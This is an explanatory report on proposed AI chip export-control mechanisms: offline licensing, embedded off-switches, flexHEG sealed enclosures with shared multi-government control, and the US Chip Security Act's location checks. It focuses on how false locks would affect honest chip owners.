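In the 2024 design, called offline licensing, a license is a small file that a regulator signs. It contains one chip's ID, a serial number and an amount of use, according to *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024). The design measures use in clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. The paper's example license allows 1,000 trillion cycles, which last just under six days at 2 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of a modern GPU.

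The chip handles licenses as follows:

1. When it starts, it confirms that its firmware is genuine.
2. It looks in its memory for a license with its own ID, a valid signature, a sensible allowance and a higher serial number than any license it has used before.
3. If it finds one, it permanently records the serial number and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip runs.
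5. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another license. If it has none, it reports an error and does no work until someone supplies one.

The chip does not need an internet connection for any of this. An owner can store several licenses in advance, so the chip moves from one to the next without a pause. The chip also doesn't have to identify what it is computing, which is why Petrie expected licensing to be simpler to build than Nvidia's mining limiter. So a legitimate program can't trigger the lock by resembling a forbidden one.

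All these checks are in the firmware, so an owner could avoid them by reinstalling a version from before licensing. Rollback protection has to prevent this, and Petrie suggests using attestation to confirm that each chip's counter has gone up. But if the first licensing firmware wrongly rejects good licenses, honest owners can't reinstall the older version either, and their chips will stay idle until the maker signs a corrected one.

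Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six, so existing chips could have had licensing within a year. Based on Nvidia's public documents, he nevertheless could not determine how much secure memory the H100 has left for recording used licenses, though it appears to have the necessary features. More than two years after his estimate, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) still described the licensed chip as a proposal. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) adds that no current hardware has the licensing mechanism, and that regulators cannot add it to chips that lack certain firmware. Those chips would remain outside the system for their useful lives.

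### What a restart costs the owner

When a chip loses power, the meter loses its contents, but the record of the used license remains. An owner whose chip restarts one day into a six-day license therefore loses the other five days. To keep them, the chip would need memory that it can rewrite but the owner cannot. If the owner could rewrite that memory, they could restore a full meter after using it up.

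Petrie suggests recording used licenses in spare fuses, which nobody can reset. But a chip may have only tens or hundreds of these fuses. If it has 100 and each license uses one, it can accept a new license every 18 days for five years. Every restart also uses up a license, so a chip restarted once a week would run out in less than two years. It could then never accept another license, and the owner would face a permanent false lock despite breaking no rule. Longer licenses would save fuses on chips that rarely restart, but they would not help this owner and would give a smuggler more time before the chip locks.

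Chips without enough secure memory could instead request permission from the regulator at every start. Each request would contain a random number so that an old reply could not be reused. This method would use no fuses, but the chip could not do any work after a restart until the regulator replied.

Losing the allowance at power-off also makes the lock stronger, because a smuggler normally has to unplug a chip to move it. Stored licenses weaken that protection, since a stolen chip could use them. Petrie therefore proposes that, before issuing more licenses, regulators ask for attestation that a chip has used its old ones. But a stockpile of licenses is an honest owner's best protection if the regulator's servers fail.

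### Ten thousand circuits on one chip

A skilled attacker with physical access to a chip needs to defeat only a few parts of a firmware lock. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the lock across thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls a simple operation that the chip needs, such as addition or routing data. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits that perform these operations.

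Each block's allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to the authorizer. The authorizer signs a license for that number, and the block checks the signature before adding to its allowance. Each operation reduces the allowance, and the block stops working when the allowance runs out. The chip is off by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen chip in a shielded building with no internet connection.

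The random numbers are long enough that old licenses are useless. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each would use roughly 36 trillion licenses in five years, at two renewals a day. Petrie calculates that even after that many licenses, the chance of a new number matching an earlier one is about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>.

The blocks are also small. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, and Petrie estimates that a whole block needs under 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use up to 400 million transistors, or about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Petrie acknowledges that fitting thousands of blocks into a chip's layout could be complicated.

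The Future of Life Institute said in *FLI's President and CEO on Trump's support for an AI 'kill switch'* (April 2026) that it had prototyped hardware for shutting down AI models. The statement did not explain what the prototype does when an honest owner's hardware fails.

### How redundancy multiplies false locks

An attacker has to defeat thousands of blocks, but an honest owner needs every one of them to work at every renewal. Petrie admits that flaws in the blocks could stop legitimate use. He expects chipmakers to control this risk with the methods they already use for other ready-made circuits in a chip.

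Nobody has mass-produced these blocks, so there is no measured failure rate. As an illustration, suppose that each block wrongly refuses one valid license in a billion. For a chip with 10,000 blocks:

chance that the chip stops = 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000,000)<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 1/100,000

A cluster of 100,000 chips would then lose about one chip at each renewal. The table compares this with chips that have fewer blocks, assuming two renewals a day.

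| Blocks per chip | Average number of chips lost per renewal | Average time between losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | About 14 years |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 5 days |
| 10,000 | 1 | 12 hours |

This example assumes that the blocks fail independently, that trying again doesn't help, and that one refusal stops the whole chip. Petrie's reason for the last assumption is that the overall computation will be faulty if any part of a chip is broken. The owner might get wrong results for a while before noticing that anything had stopped.

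Trying again would fix most brief glitches, because the block would generate a new number and probably accept the next license. A block with a permanent defect would refuse every license, so the authorizer could not help even an owner it was sure was honest, and the owner would need a new processor. A large operator could replace two chips a day, but each loss might also interrupt a training run.

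Makers could reduce these losses by adding spare circuits, so that a chip keeps working even if one block stops working. If every fault in the example were permanent, the cluster would lose about 3,600 chips over five years without the spares and about 65 with them. An attacker would gain very little, because they would still have to defeat 9,999 blocks. The spares seem well worth the extra space on the chip.

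Spares don't help much when many blocks have the same fault. Petrie recommends mixing several designs on each chip, so that an attacker who finds a flaw in one still can't use the chip. The owner then needs all the designs to work. If one rejects valid licenses, every chip that contains it could stop on the same day.

Some alternative designs also tolerate restarts poorly. One replaces the random number with a counter made of about 2,000 one-time bits. Daily licenses would use about 1,825 of them in five years, leaving about 175 for restarts, or about three a month. Another design uses no cryptography. Each license reveals part of a secret stored in the block, so an honest owner with an unreliable power supply would gradually weaken this part of the lock. Petrie's estimate of the design's strength assumes about 100 licenses in five years and few restarts.

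### Losing or leaking the authorizer's key

If someone destroys every copy of the authorizer's private key, the chips that rely on it will eventually permanently stop working. A thief who copies the key can license all of those chips.

Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several countries or regions, guarding them physically, and using hardware security modules. Requiring a quorum of several parties to sign can protect against loss and theft. Petrie's 2024 paper gives two-thirds of the approved regulators as a possible threshold.

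| Signatures required | Stolen keys that let a thief issue licenses | Lost keys that stop all licensing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |

Requiring all three signatures in a group of three gives the best protection against theft, but a single lost key then stops every chip. Refusing to sign has the same effect as losing a key, so under the two-of-three rule, any two governments could stop the third's chips by withholding their signatures. Ansari lists how to handle an unresponsive signatory and how to manage the keys among the open questions about shared control. Giving the power to one party would avoid those questions, but Ansari expects many states to reject this.

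The number of signatures is also a problem. As Petrie describes the 2025 design, every block needs its own license, so a cluster of 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each would need a billion signatures per renewal. At two renewals a day, each member of a quorum would have to produce about 23,000 signatures a second for that cluster alone, too many for people to review individually. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest that approvals could be automatic under normal conditions. If approvals are automatic, a quorum protects against a mistaken refusal only if its members keep separate records. An error in a shared list of approved chips would affect every member's signature.

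Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips. If a maker divided 1,000,000 chips into 20 equal batches, one lost or stolen key would affect 50,000 chips instead of all 1,000,000. That is still five times the 10,000 chips that Petrie treats as a large-scale breach. The authorizer would also have to guard and back up 20 keys.

Petrie's two designs differ most in what happens after a key is lost or stolen. The 2024 design stores the regulator's public key in the firmware, so the chip's maker could sign an update with a new one. That would let honest owners recover the use of their chips, but anyone who controls the maker's signing key can also take over the lock. The 2025 design builds the public key into the circuit itself. This avoids mistakes in chip setup and prevents the maker from changing the key later, but no update can replace a lost or stolen key. Giving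 each batch its own key is also harder, because the maker would have to change part of the circuit's pattern between batches.

A maker could build spare public keys into every block, much as Caliptra's makers can prepare several signing keys. The authorizer would then have to keep the matching private keys safe for years without using them. Spares would let honest owners recover from a lost key, but after a theft the blocks would also need a way to stop accepting the stolen key.

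### When licenses cannot reach the chip

If a data center's connection to the authorizer were cut, all its chips would eventually stop. Petrie proposes licenses that last for days, which gives engineers time to restore the connection. If they can't, the owner could send requests by satellite or have someone carry them on a storage device.

Chips built to the 2025 design lose their license when they lose power, so a license that lasts for days helps only while the power stays on. A storm that cuts the network often cuts the power too. Under the 2024 design, the owner could then use licenses stored on site, which makes that older, less secure design better for the owner in this kind of emergency.

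The random numbers from 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each would take up about 16 gigabytes, so a courier could carry them on a USB stick. But the chips have to stay on until the courier returns with the licenses. If the power fails again, the blocks will generate new numbers and the courier will have to repeat the trip.

Some data centers keep their computers disconnected from the internet to protect secrets. With the 2024 design, their owners could email a list of chip IDs and load the licenses they receive back. The 2025 design needs fresh data from inside the chips for each request. Petrie estimates this at about 10 kilobytes per request, but 10,000 blocks would produce 160 kilobytes. Petrie also accepts that owners may worry about leaks. Random numbers are hard to check for leaks because encrypted secrets look just like them.

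The authorizer has to choose how long licenses last before it knows what will go wrong. A three-day license could be too short for a remote site waiting for a courier. A 30-day license would allow time for the delivery, but a chip that stayed on could keep working for up to 30 days after the regulator decided to stop it.

### Appeals and emergency licenses

The designs specify how a chip checks a decision, but not who makes it. Petrie leaves that question out of scope in his 2025 paper. In his 2024 paper, he does not name a regulator, but he argues that chip makers probably should not decide, because a company may approve a customer to avoid bad publicity. Makers could still deliver the licenses from their servers. If a license did not arrive, the owner would then need to find out whether the regulator had refused it or the maker's server had lost it.

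Neither paper includes an appeals process. A regulator could review its own decisions, but it would be slow to admit mistakes that left chips idle. A court would be more independent, but it might take months to settle a case about a six-day license.

The evidence an owner needs depends on what went wrong. After a power cut, attestation could show that the chip had already used its license, and the regulator could automatically issue a new one. A faulty security block is harder to prove, and somebody would have to test the chip. The owner can show that the authorizer signed a license for a particular number, but not that the block produced that number, because blocks in the main design have no secret key to sign it with.

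The hardest case is probably a license denied because of mistaken facts. Al Ramiah and colleagues would allow a regulator to deny renewal if a chip moves to a prohibited country or has links to a disallowed actor. Petrie suggests refusing licenses for chips that inspectors cannot find. Inspectors would also be unable to find a chip that its owner had sent away for repair, and the owner's only proof might be a repair receipt. A smuggler could forge such a receipt, as thieves have forged receipts for iPhones.

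Owners could get temporary licenses while they wait for a decision, but then every smuggler would appeal. The rental price of the chips gives a rough idea of what such a license is worth:

value = number of chips × days allowed × daily rental price

Suppose a chip rents for $50 a day, and a smuggler asks for emergency licenses for 2,400 chips, the number in the Malaysian case. Three-day licenses would be worth $360,000, and 30-day licenses $3.6 million. An honest owner of the same number of chips would lose as much if they sat idle, so the rental price alone doesn't justify being strict about granting emergency licenses.

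Short emergency licenses limit the harm from each mistake if someone investigates before renewing them. Some proposals would slow a chip instead of stopping it. RAND's version would leave 1% of normal performance, according to Ansari. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) describes controls that can cut performance by up to 80%.

An emergency license tied to one chip and one random number is useless on any other chip. During a large outage, an authorizer might be tempted to issue a broader one, such as a code that works on every chip in a batch. For a batch of 50,000 chips, 30 days of use would be worth $75 million at the same price. That would give a thief a good reason to steal the code, or to cause an outage so that the authorizer issues it.

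## Sealed enclosures and shared control: the flexHEG proposal

Petrie's licensing designs put the lock inside the AI chip and leave open who should decide which chips may run. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would put the lock in a second processor, seal that processor and the AI chip in one enclosure, and let several governments share control of the lock's rules. The idea came from David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, commissioned a three-part report on it, which Petrie, Onni Aarne and others completed in April 2025.

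### A second processor beside the AI chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls the added component a guarantee processor. It sits between the AI chip and everything outside the enclosure, so it can check the data and instructions that pass in either direction. Its design would be open to inspection and could build on OpenTitan or Caliptra.

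The guarantee processor can report on the chip's work or restrict it. It might count the calculations that went into a model and sign a statement that the total stayed below an agreed limit. The statement reveals nothing else about the model, so rival governments could check each other's developers without learning their secrets. The processor can also block work that breaks a rule, such as a training run above the limit. A chip that only reports can't lock anyone out, although a faulty report could still lead to a false accusation.

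Software alone could in theory prove some of the same claims, but IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* argues that the cryptography still requires far too much computation to be practical for AI.

In *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) presented the idea as a set of security requirements that would preserve the owner's trust and leave no channel for covert surveillance. In the original version, chips would enforce the rules on their own. No authority would need to know who owned them, and no later update could make the chips report to one. Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions probably could not achieve this. Doing so would require flawless software and a flawless enclosure, and some rules depend on what a person intends to do with a result, which a chip can't detect. They expect that inspectors would have to visit occasionally, which requires a registry of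 owners and locations. The registry would take away some of the owners' privacy, but it would help an honest owner prove that a locked chip is theirs.

The guarantee processor may also misclassify permitted work as prohibited. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes some checks that would infer what a chip is doing from signs such as its power use and network traffic. An owner whose program wrongly fails such a check may not want to show it to a regulator. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the owner could instead supply a small, harmless program that triggers the same mistake. The regulator could then correct the check without seeing the original program, but would have to ensure that the correction didn't also allow prohibited work.

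### Broken seals, erased keys and dead chips

The enclosure stops the owner from disconnecting the guarantee processor. A tamper-evident enclosure uses seals and cameras, like those that inspectors use to monitor nuclear material, to show afterward that somebody opened it. A tamper-responsive enclosure uses sensors to detect tampering and immediately erases keys or permanently disables the chip. A false alarm affects an honest owner very differently depending on whether the enclosure only records it, erases keys, or disables the chip.

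| Enclosure | What happens after an alarm | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident | Inspectors find a damaged seal or a suspicious recording | An inspection and a new seal, while the chip keeps working |
| Tamper-responsive, erases keys | The chip loses its secrets, including the key that signs its reports | Any data that only those keys could unlock, and reports that nobody can trust until the chip has a new key |
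| Tamper-responsive, disables the chip | The chip never works again | The chip |

If one enclosure in 1,000 had a false alarm each year, a company with 100,000 chips in separate enclosures would have about 100 false alarms a year. At a hypothetical price of $30,000 per chip, permanently disabling the chips would cost the company about $3 million a year. With tamper-evident seals, it would instead need to carry out about 100 inspections. Putting 72 chips in each enclosure would reduce false alarms to between one and two a year, but each would destroy 72 chips, so the average loss would be the same.

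According to Petrie and Aarne, tamper evidence is enough when the purpose is to verify how someone has used a chip, because a government that wants to cheat secretly has to avoid leaving traces. It doesn't stop a government that openly abandons an agreement and no longer cares about broken seals. To constrain that government, the enclosure has to disable the chip before anyone can remove the guarantee processor.

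*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an earlier memo, set this stricter standard for every device. Even with highly sophisticated tampering, it should not be feasible to bypass the check and still have a usable chip. The sensors need power even when the chip is unplugged, so the memo listed batteries and, as one possible fail-safe, a mechanism that destroys the chip when the battery runs out. An attacker could then not defeat the sensors by waiting for the battery to die, but an honest owner who left spare chips in storage too long could lose all of them. Petrie's off-switches also stop a chip that loses power, but a new license restarts it.

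Honest owners would bear this risk even though the enclosure might not stop the strongest attackers. Four devices, sold by IBM and Private Machines, hold the top rating under the main US standard for such enclosures, and nobody has publicly broken them. Petrie and Aarne nevertheless think a nation-state could probably defeat the best enclosures available, though they find the cost per device hard to estimate. If that cost is high, an enclosure could still make unlocking thousands of chips impractical.

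### Why the alarm is separate

Petrie and colleagues propose keeping the tamper sensors and the tamper response completely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger the response remotely. The guarantee processor has to accept updates and data from outside. If it could also destroy the chip, a firmware flaw or stolen signing keys might let an attacker destroy every chip of that type.

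With the two systems separate, an attacker who took over the guarantee processors could still stop the chips from working, but the chips would be intact and corrected firmware might restore them. To destroy chips, the attacker would have to reach each enclosure physically. The group that extorted Nvidia over its mining limit could threaten only to publish stolen files, whereas a remote self-destruct command would have given it a much stronger threat.

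A drawback of this separation is that nobody could cancel a false alarm remotely either. If a batch of sensors turned out to be too sensitive, a firmware update to the guarantee processor presumably couldn't adjust them, so makers would need to test the sensors thoroughly before sealing them in.

Petrie and Aarne also suggest using several sensors, any of which can trigger the response, so that an attacker can't succeed by defeating just one. This multiplies false alarms, as Petrie's thousands of security blocks do. If ten independent sensors each gave one false alarm in 10,000 years, the enclosure would have about one per 1,000 years, the rate in the example above. Requiring two sensors to agree would prevent most of these alarms, but an attacker who disabled all but one sensor could then open the enclosure.

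### Repairing hardware that should stay sealed

Petrie and Aarne list 25 design goals, including rare false positives and little effect on hardware reliability. They set no maximum rate for either, but they roughly limit the increase in cost to 1% to 2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations require it, and 20% if there is high-level support.

Hardware failures are common in AI training. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's account of training Llama 3 on 16,000 Nvidia chips. The run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware issues. Many such faults don't require anyone to open a server, but some do. Petrie and Aarne would prefer that nobody open an enclosure once it has been closed. If technicians can open it, an attacker may be able to pass off tampering as a repair.

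An enclosure around one chip limits the loss when something inside breaks. An enclosure around a server or a whole rack is easier to design because it doesn't have to fit closely around each chip and its cooling system. A modern AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, and all of it has to get out through the enclosure. But a larger enclosure contains more parts that can fail, and an attacker who gets into it reaches more chips.

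Petrie and Aarne propose putting more chips in an enclosure than its owner needs, so that it could keep running after several fail. Solid-state drives already have spare memory that takes over as other parts wear out.

Suppose that a rack of 72 chips stays sealed for four years and that 2% of the working chips fail permanently each year. On average, between five and six chips would fail, which gives an idea of how many spares the rack might need.

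| Working chips the owner needs | Spares | Chance that enough still work after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0 | 0.3% |
| 64 | 8 | 90% |
| 62 | 10 | 98% |

Ten spares for 62 chips means buying 16% more chips, which is within Petrie and Aarne's limit only when there is high-level support. An owner who could use all 72 chips at first and accept a gradual decline would lose less. The calculation also assumes that chips fail independently, and it leaves out shared parts. A failed network switch or a leak in the cooling system could stop the whole rack, however many spare chips it had. Spares are harder to use when chips connect in a grid, as Google's AI chips do, because one failed chip disrupts the routes between the others.

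The development plan in the same report begins with a tamper-evident enclosure that could be ready in one to three years. It would include rules for supervised repairs, so technicians could open a server without giving anyone a chance to tamper with it. This seems a better starting point than a permanently sealed rack, because nobody yet knows how often the sensors would give false alarms. Data centers already have cameras, and an owner could replace a broken chip instead of abandoning it.

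### Three signatures out of five

Whoever controls the guarantee processor's updates can change its rules, so Petrie and Aarne propose that the processor accept an update only if at least *k* of *n* named parties have signed it. It would count multiple signatures from the same party as one.

If five governments each hold a key and changing the rules takes three signatures, any three of the other four can still approve an update after one loses its key. They should replace the missing key quickly, because two refusals are now enough to block an update instead of three. If two more keys are lost before then, the remaining two governments can't approve anything, including an update to replace the lost keys. The table compares this rule with the alternatives.

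| Signatures needed | All five keys available | One key lost | Three keys lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | Any two can change the rules | Any two of the other four can | Both remaining parties must agree |
| 3 of 5 | Any three can | Any three of the other four can | Nobody can |
| 4 of 5 | Any four can | All four remaining parties must agree | Nobody can |
| 5 of 5 | All five must agree | Nobody can | Nobody can |

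A higher threshold protects against capture, in which a few parties impose rules on the rest, but makes deadlock more likely. It takes *k* parties to impose an update and *n* − *k* + 1 to block one. These numbers add up to *n* + 1, which is six in this case, so each signature added to the threshold means that imposing an update takes one more party and blocking one takes one fewer.

An update can also change who approves later updates. Under a three-of-five rule, three governments could vote to remove the other two permanently. Petrie and Aarne allow different thresholds for different kinds of update, so the group could require four signatures to change its membership. That would protect a minority of two, but the group could then replace one lost key and not two, because only three governments would be left to sign. Those three could still change ordinary rules.

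Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that a majority could write a rule that slows only the chips or models that one country mainly uses. They expect major states to insist on enough votes to block new rules on their own. They put that number at *n* − *k*, but it is *n* − *k* + 1. In the three-of-five case, a state with two votes could not block a rule, because the others would still have the three votes needed to pass it.

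Countries may also distrust each other's hardware. Two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor, with the chip locking whenever the two disagree. A backdoor in one processor would then be useless on its own, but a fault in either could lock out an honest owner. Petrie and Aarne mention using three processors that vote, which should let the chip keep working when one fails.

### When the rules expire

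If owners could ignore updates, they would have little reason to install stricter rules. Aarne and Petrie would therefore give each version of the rules a limited lifetime, such as three months. After that, the chip locks unless its owner has installed a newer version. The first versions might last only a month, so that fixes for early bugs reach every chip quickly.

The proposal's basic arrangement requires every approver, each probably a major state or group of states, to sign each change. This makes abuse difficult, but one refusal could eventually lock every chip. A state that had secretly found a way around the lock on its own chips could refuse to sign and shut down everyone else's. Owners whose chips locked this way could appeal only to the governments in the dispute, even though they had broken no rule.

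Aarne and Petrie's remedy is to let a smaller group extend the existing rules. Suppose the current version expires on March 31 and five governments can't agree on its replacement. If three of them sign an extension to June 30, the chips keep working under the old rules while negotiations continue.

Extensions create another opportunity to cheat. If one signature is enough, a government could publicly approve stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for its own data centers. The chips there would have no way of knowing that newer rules existed. Aarne and Petrie discuss three defenses:

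- Requiring more signatures for an extension makes secret ones harder but, as with shared control of licenses, a few governments could then hold up the rest.
- Attestation can show which version each chip is running, and rollback protection keeps it from returning to the old one. But a government could say that some chips were lost in transit when they were really in a secret data center.
- Each approver could keep its signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

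Aarne and Petrie also consider accepting the veto, on the grounds that AI development affects everyone and should have the consent of all major stakeholders. The veto would be hard on companies whose work stopped because of an unrelated dispute between governments. They think it would be more workable if it covered only chips for AI research and let chips running finished models continue under basic rules.

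For licenses, the flexHEG proposal suggests that a chip could accept one from any of several major states, so it would stop only if all of them refused. This protects honest owners well, including when one government's servers fail or its officials make a mistake. But a smuggler would need a license from only one friendly or careless government.

The flexHEG proposal also includes political limits. Governments could commit in national law to using the system only against genuine threats to international security, and enforcement would apply only to specialized AI chips, not to personal devices. These limits depend on governments keeping their promises, whereas a chip that can only report gives its authorizer no direct way to stop anyone's work.

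### A minimum that nobody can revoke

Aarne and Petrie's strongest protection for owners is a baseline ruleset, a set of permissions that remains when the current rules or license expire. They compare it to a bill of rights. The ruleset might always let a chip run any program as part of a small cluster with a slow outside connection. It might also let the chip run particular programs that authorities had once approved as safe, such as a finished AI model or a common scientific simulation. Petrie and Aarne describe another version that slows the chip but never stops it.

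With a baseline, a missed update or a deadlock among governments would do much less harm. A hospital running an approved model or a university with a few chips could continue. A company training a leading model on 100,000 chips would still have to stop, because no small-cluster exemption could cover its work.

The proposal itself describes a serious problem with a baseline that nobody can revoke, which is that nobody can force owners to install a correction either. If researchers found a flaw, honest owners might install a fix, but anyone using the flaw to evade the rules would keep the old version. Even approving a model permanently is risky, since its dangers may become clear only after its release. Choosing what the baseline permits is also difficult. If it permits too much, the lock achieves little, and if it permits too little, owners hardly benefit. Aarne and Petrie think a baseline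 would be too hard to build into early versions.

The flexHEG proposal describes a simpler protection called a ratchet, which lets rules change only by becoming more permissive. An honest owner could never lose a permission through an update. The ratchet needs no expiry dates, because owners can decline any update that doesn't benefit them. Like the baseline, it gives nobody a way to make owners correct a flaw in the original firmware. It also prevents governments from responding to a newly discovered danger.

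### Prototypes and criticism in 2026

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* forecast compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. Developers have built some parts. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that monitors a chip's power use from outside, and PL Network, a directory of technology projects, lists a team that has demonstrated prototypes of open, tamper-proof hardware. In a 2025 talk at the Security BSides Las Vegas conference, *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a researcher reported testing a destructive tamper response on an older data-center GPU but left permits, safe handling and disposal for later work.

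Ansari's low grade for on-chip counters also covered flexHEG's. In April 2026, he considered one enclosed processor easier to protect than thousands of separate circuits, but called it a single point of failure. He also noted that nobody had published how much performance a chip would lose by sending all its data through that processor. A slow guarantee processor would burden every owner, including those whose chips were never falsely locked.

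Ansari argues that the right standard is tamper evidence, as in international nuclear inspections, rather than absolute protection against tampering. This standard would spare honest owners the worst result of a false alarm, but it depends on inspectors being able to visit. Ma and Forzani object to complete shutdowns because many threats don't call for one and because it would disrupt other work on the same system.

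False locks could weaken the system if they drive honest owners away from it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that overly detailed hardware rules risk false positives and costs that push people toward chips without such controls. Those chips will be plentiful for years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in flexHEG hardware would displace older ones in leading AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work on the new hardware.

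Some newer proposals rely less on the chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would combine on-chip mechanisms with tamper-proof cameras and inspectors. If these measures didn't give enough assurance, owners would have to turn their chips off, with continued checks by inspectors or other approved methods to confirm that they stayed off. An owner who was wrongly suspected would lose time but could later turn the same chips back on.

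*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a data center's clusters and the outside world instead of monitoring individual chips or servers. Technicians could then presumably replace a broken chip without opening a sealed enclosure.

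## The Chip Security Act and the argument over kill switches

Sealed enclosures and shared control would need new hardware and agreements between governments. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require much less. Exporters of advanced AI chips would need a way to check that the chips had not gone to China or another prohibited country, but a chip that failed the check would not have to stop working. An honest owner could keep using it but might be suspected of smuggling.

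### From a 2025 bill to the defense package

Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan, both Republicans, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It originally gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), that version gave Commerce a year and let it choose other methods, such as inspections.

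Supporters then tried to add the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. In July, a package of changes to the Senate's defense bill was due to include it and two other bills on chip exports, according to *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Progress was slow, partly because Democrats had voted against opening debate, objecting to the Iran war and the bill's cost. By mid-October, the full House had passed its defense bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed its own, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

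On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding the chip bills to the defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, described his approval as the last one needed. As of December 4, congressional leaders had not released the final text but were expected to within days. Both chambers would then have to pass the bill and the president would have to sign it. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law if it stays in the bill.

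### What exporters would have to do

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a version offered to the House defense bill on June 28, sets out the plan in detail, though the final text may differ. It covers data center AI chips, and products containing them, that are exported, moved from one foreign country to another, or transferred within a foreign country. Existing export law counts a change of user as a transfer within a country, so the rules could reach second-hand sales abroad. They would not apply to chips in the United States.

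The table shows Commerce's deadlines, with example dates that assume the president signs the bill on December 31, 2026.

| Time after signing | Example date | What Commerce has to do by then |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | July 29, 2027 | Tell Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | September 27, 2027 | Publish draft rules |
| 1 year | December 31, 2027 | Issue final rules and require a mechanism on exported chips |
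| 2 years | December 31, 2028 | Report on whether to require stronger mechanisms |

Commerce could then take up to two more years to require the stronger mechanisms. Rehman, who has no legal background, thinks these periods are much too long and wants Commerce to finish well before the deadlines.

Huizenga's text lists three ways to check on a chip, and Commerce can approve others. An inspector can visit the data center and count the chips. An American company, or another company that Commerce considers reliable, can state that it still has them all. The chip can also respond to timed messages from a trusted server. Commerce can require different methods for different regions or companies.

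The attestation in the bill is a statement by a company, not by a device. An American company making one must show that it keeps continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. If it sends a chip abroad for repair, it must do the work itself or directly supervise it. An owner who prefers an independent workshop might therefore have to use a method other than attestation. However, nothing in the chip would stop it from working at such a workshop, as location conditions reportedly did in Newag's trains.

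Inspections need no new technology, but Rehman points out that the text describes them only as "periodic". An owner who knows the date can prepare, which is how the smuggler in the Malaysian case fooled inspectors. Inspectors would therefore have to arrive unannounced and return later.

The March version required chips to have a mechanism "to the maximum extent practicable". Huizenga's June text requires one to the extent consistent with Commerce's recommendations to Congress. This gives Commerce more discretion, which it could use to spare honest owners from an unreliable check, but also to accept a weak one.

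### How a reply limits the distance

Timed checks depend on the speed of light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond. The message has to reach the chip and come back, so:

maximum distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a signed reply from a chip after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometers away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometers away, but not in Hainan or anywhere in mainland China. Hainan, the large island off China's south coast, is almost 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds.

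If the reply takes 20 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometers away, a range that includes much of southern China. It could be in Guangzhou, or in Kuala Lumpur behind a congested network link.

Congestion can only make a chip look farther away, so the fastest of many replies is the best evidence of its location. If a chip answers 1,000 messages in a day and 999 of the replies are slow, a single reply in 4 milliseconds still rules out China. Repeating the check is therefore a good way to recover from most network faults. It can happen automatically, without anyone reviewing documents, and it doesn't help smugglers, because a chip in China is too far from Singapore to reply that quickly no matter how many times it tries.

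The servers have to be near the chips, especially when the chips are close to a border. Hanoi is roughly 140 kilometers from China, so a server there could rule out that a chip was in China only if the chip's reply arrived in less than about 1 millisecond. More distant servers might never be able to confirm that an honest data center in Hanoi is outside China, however many times they tested it.

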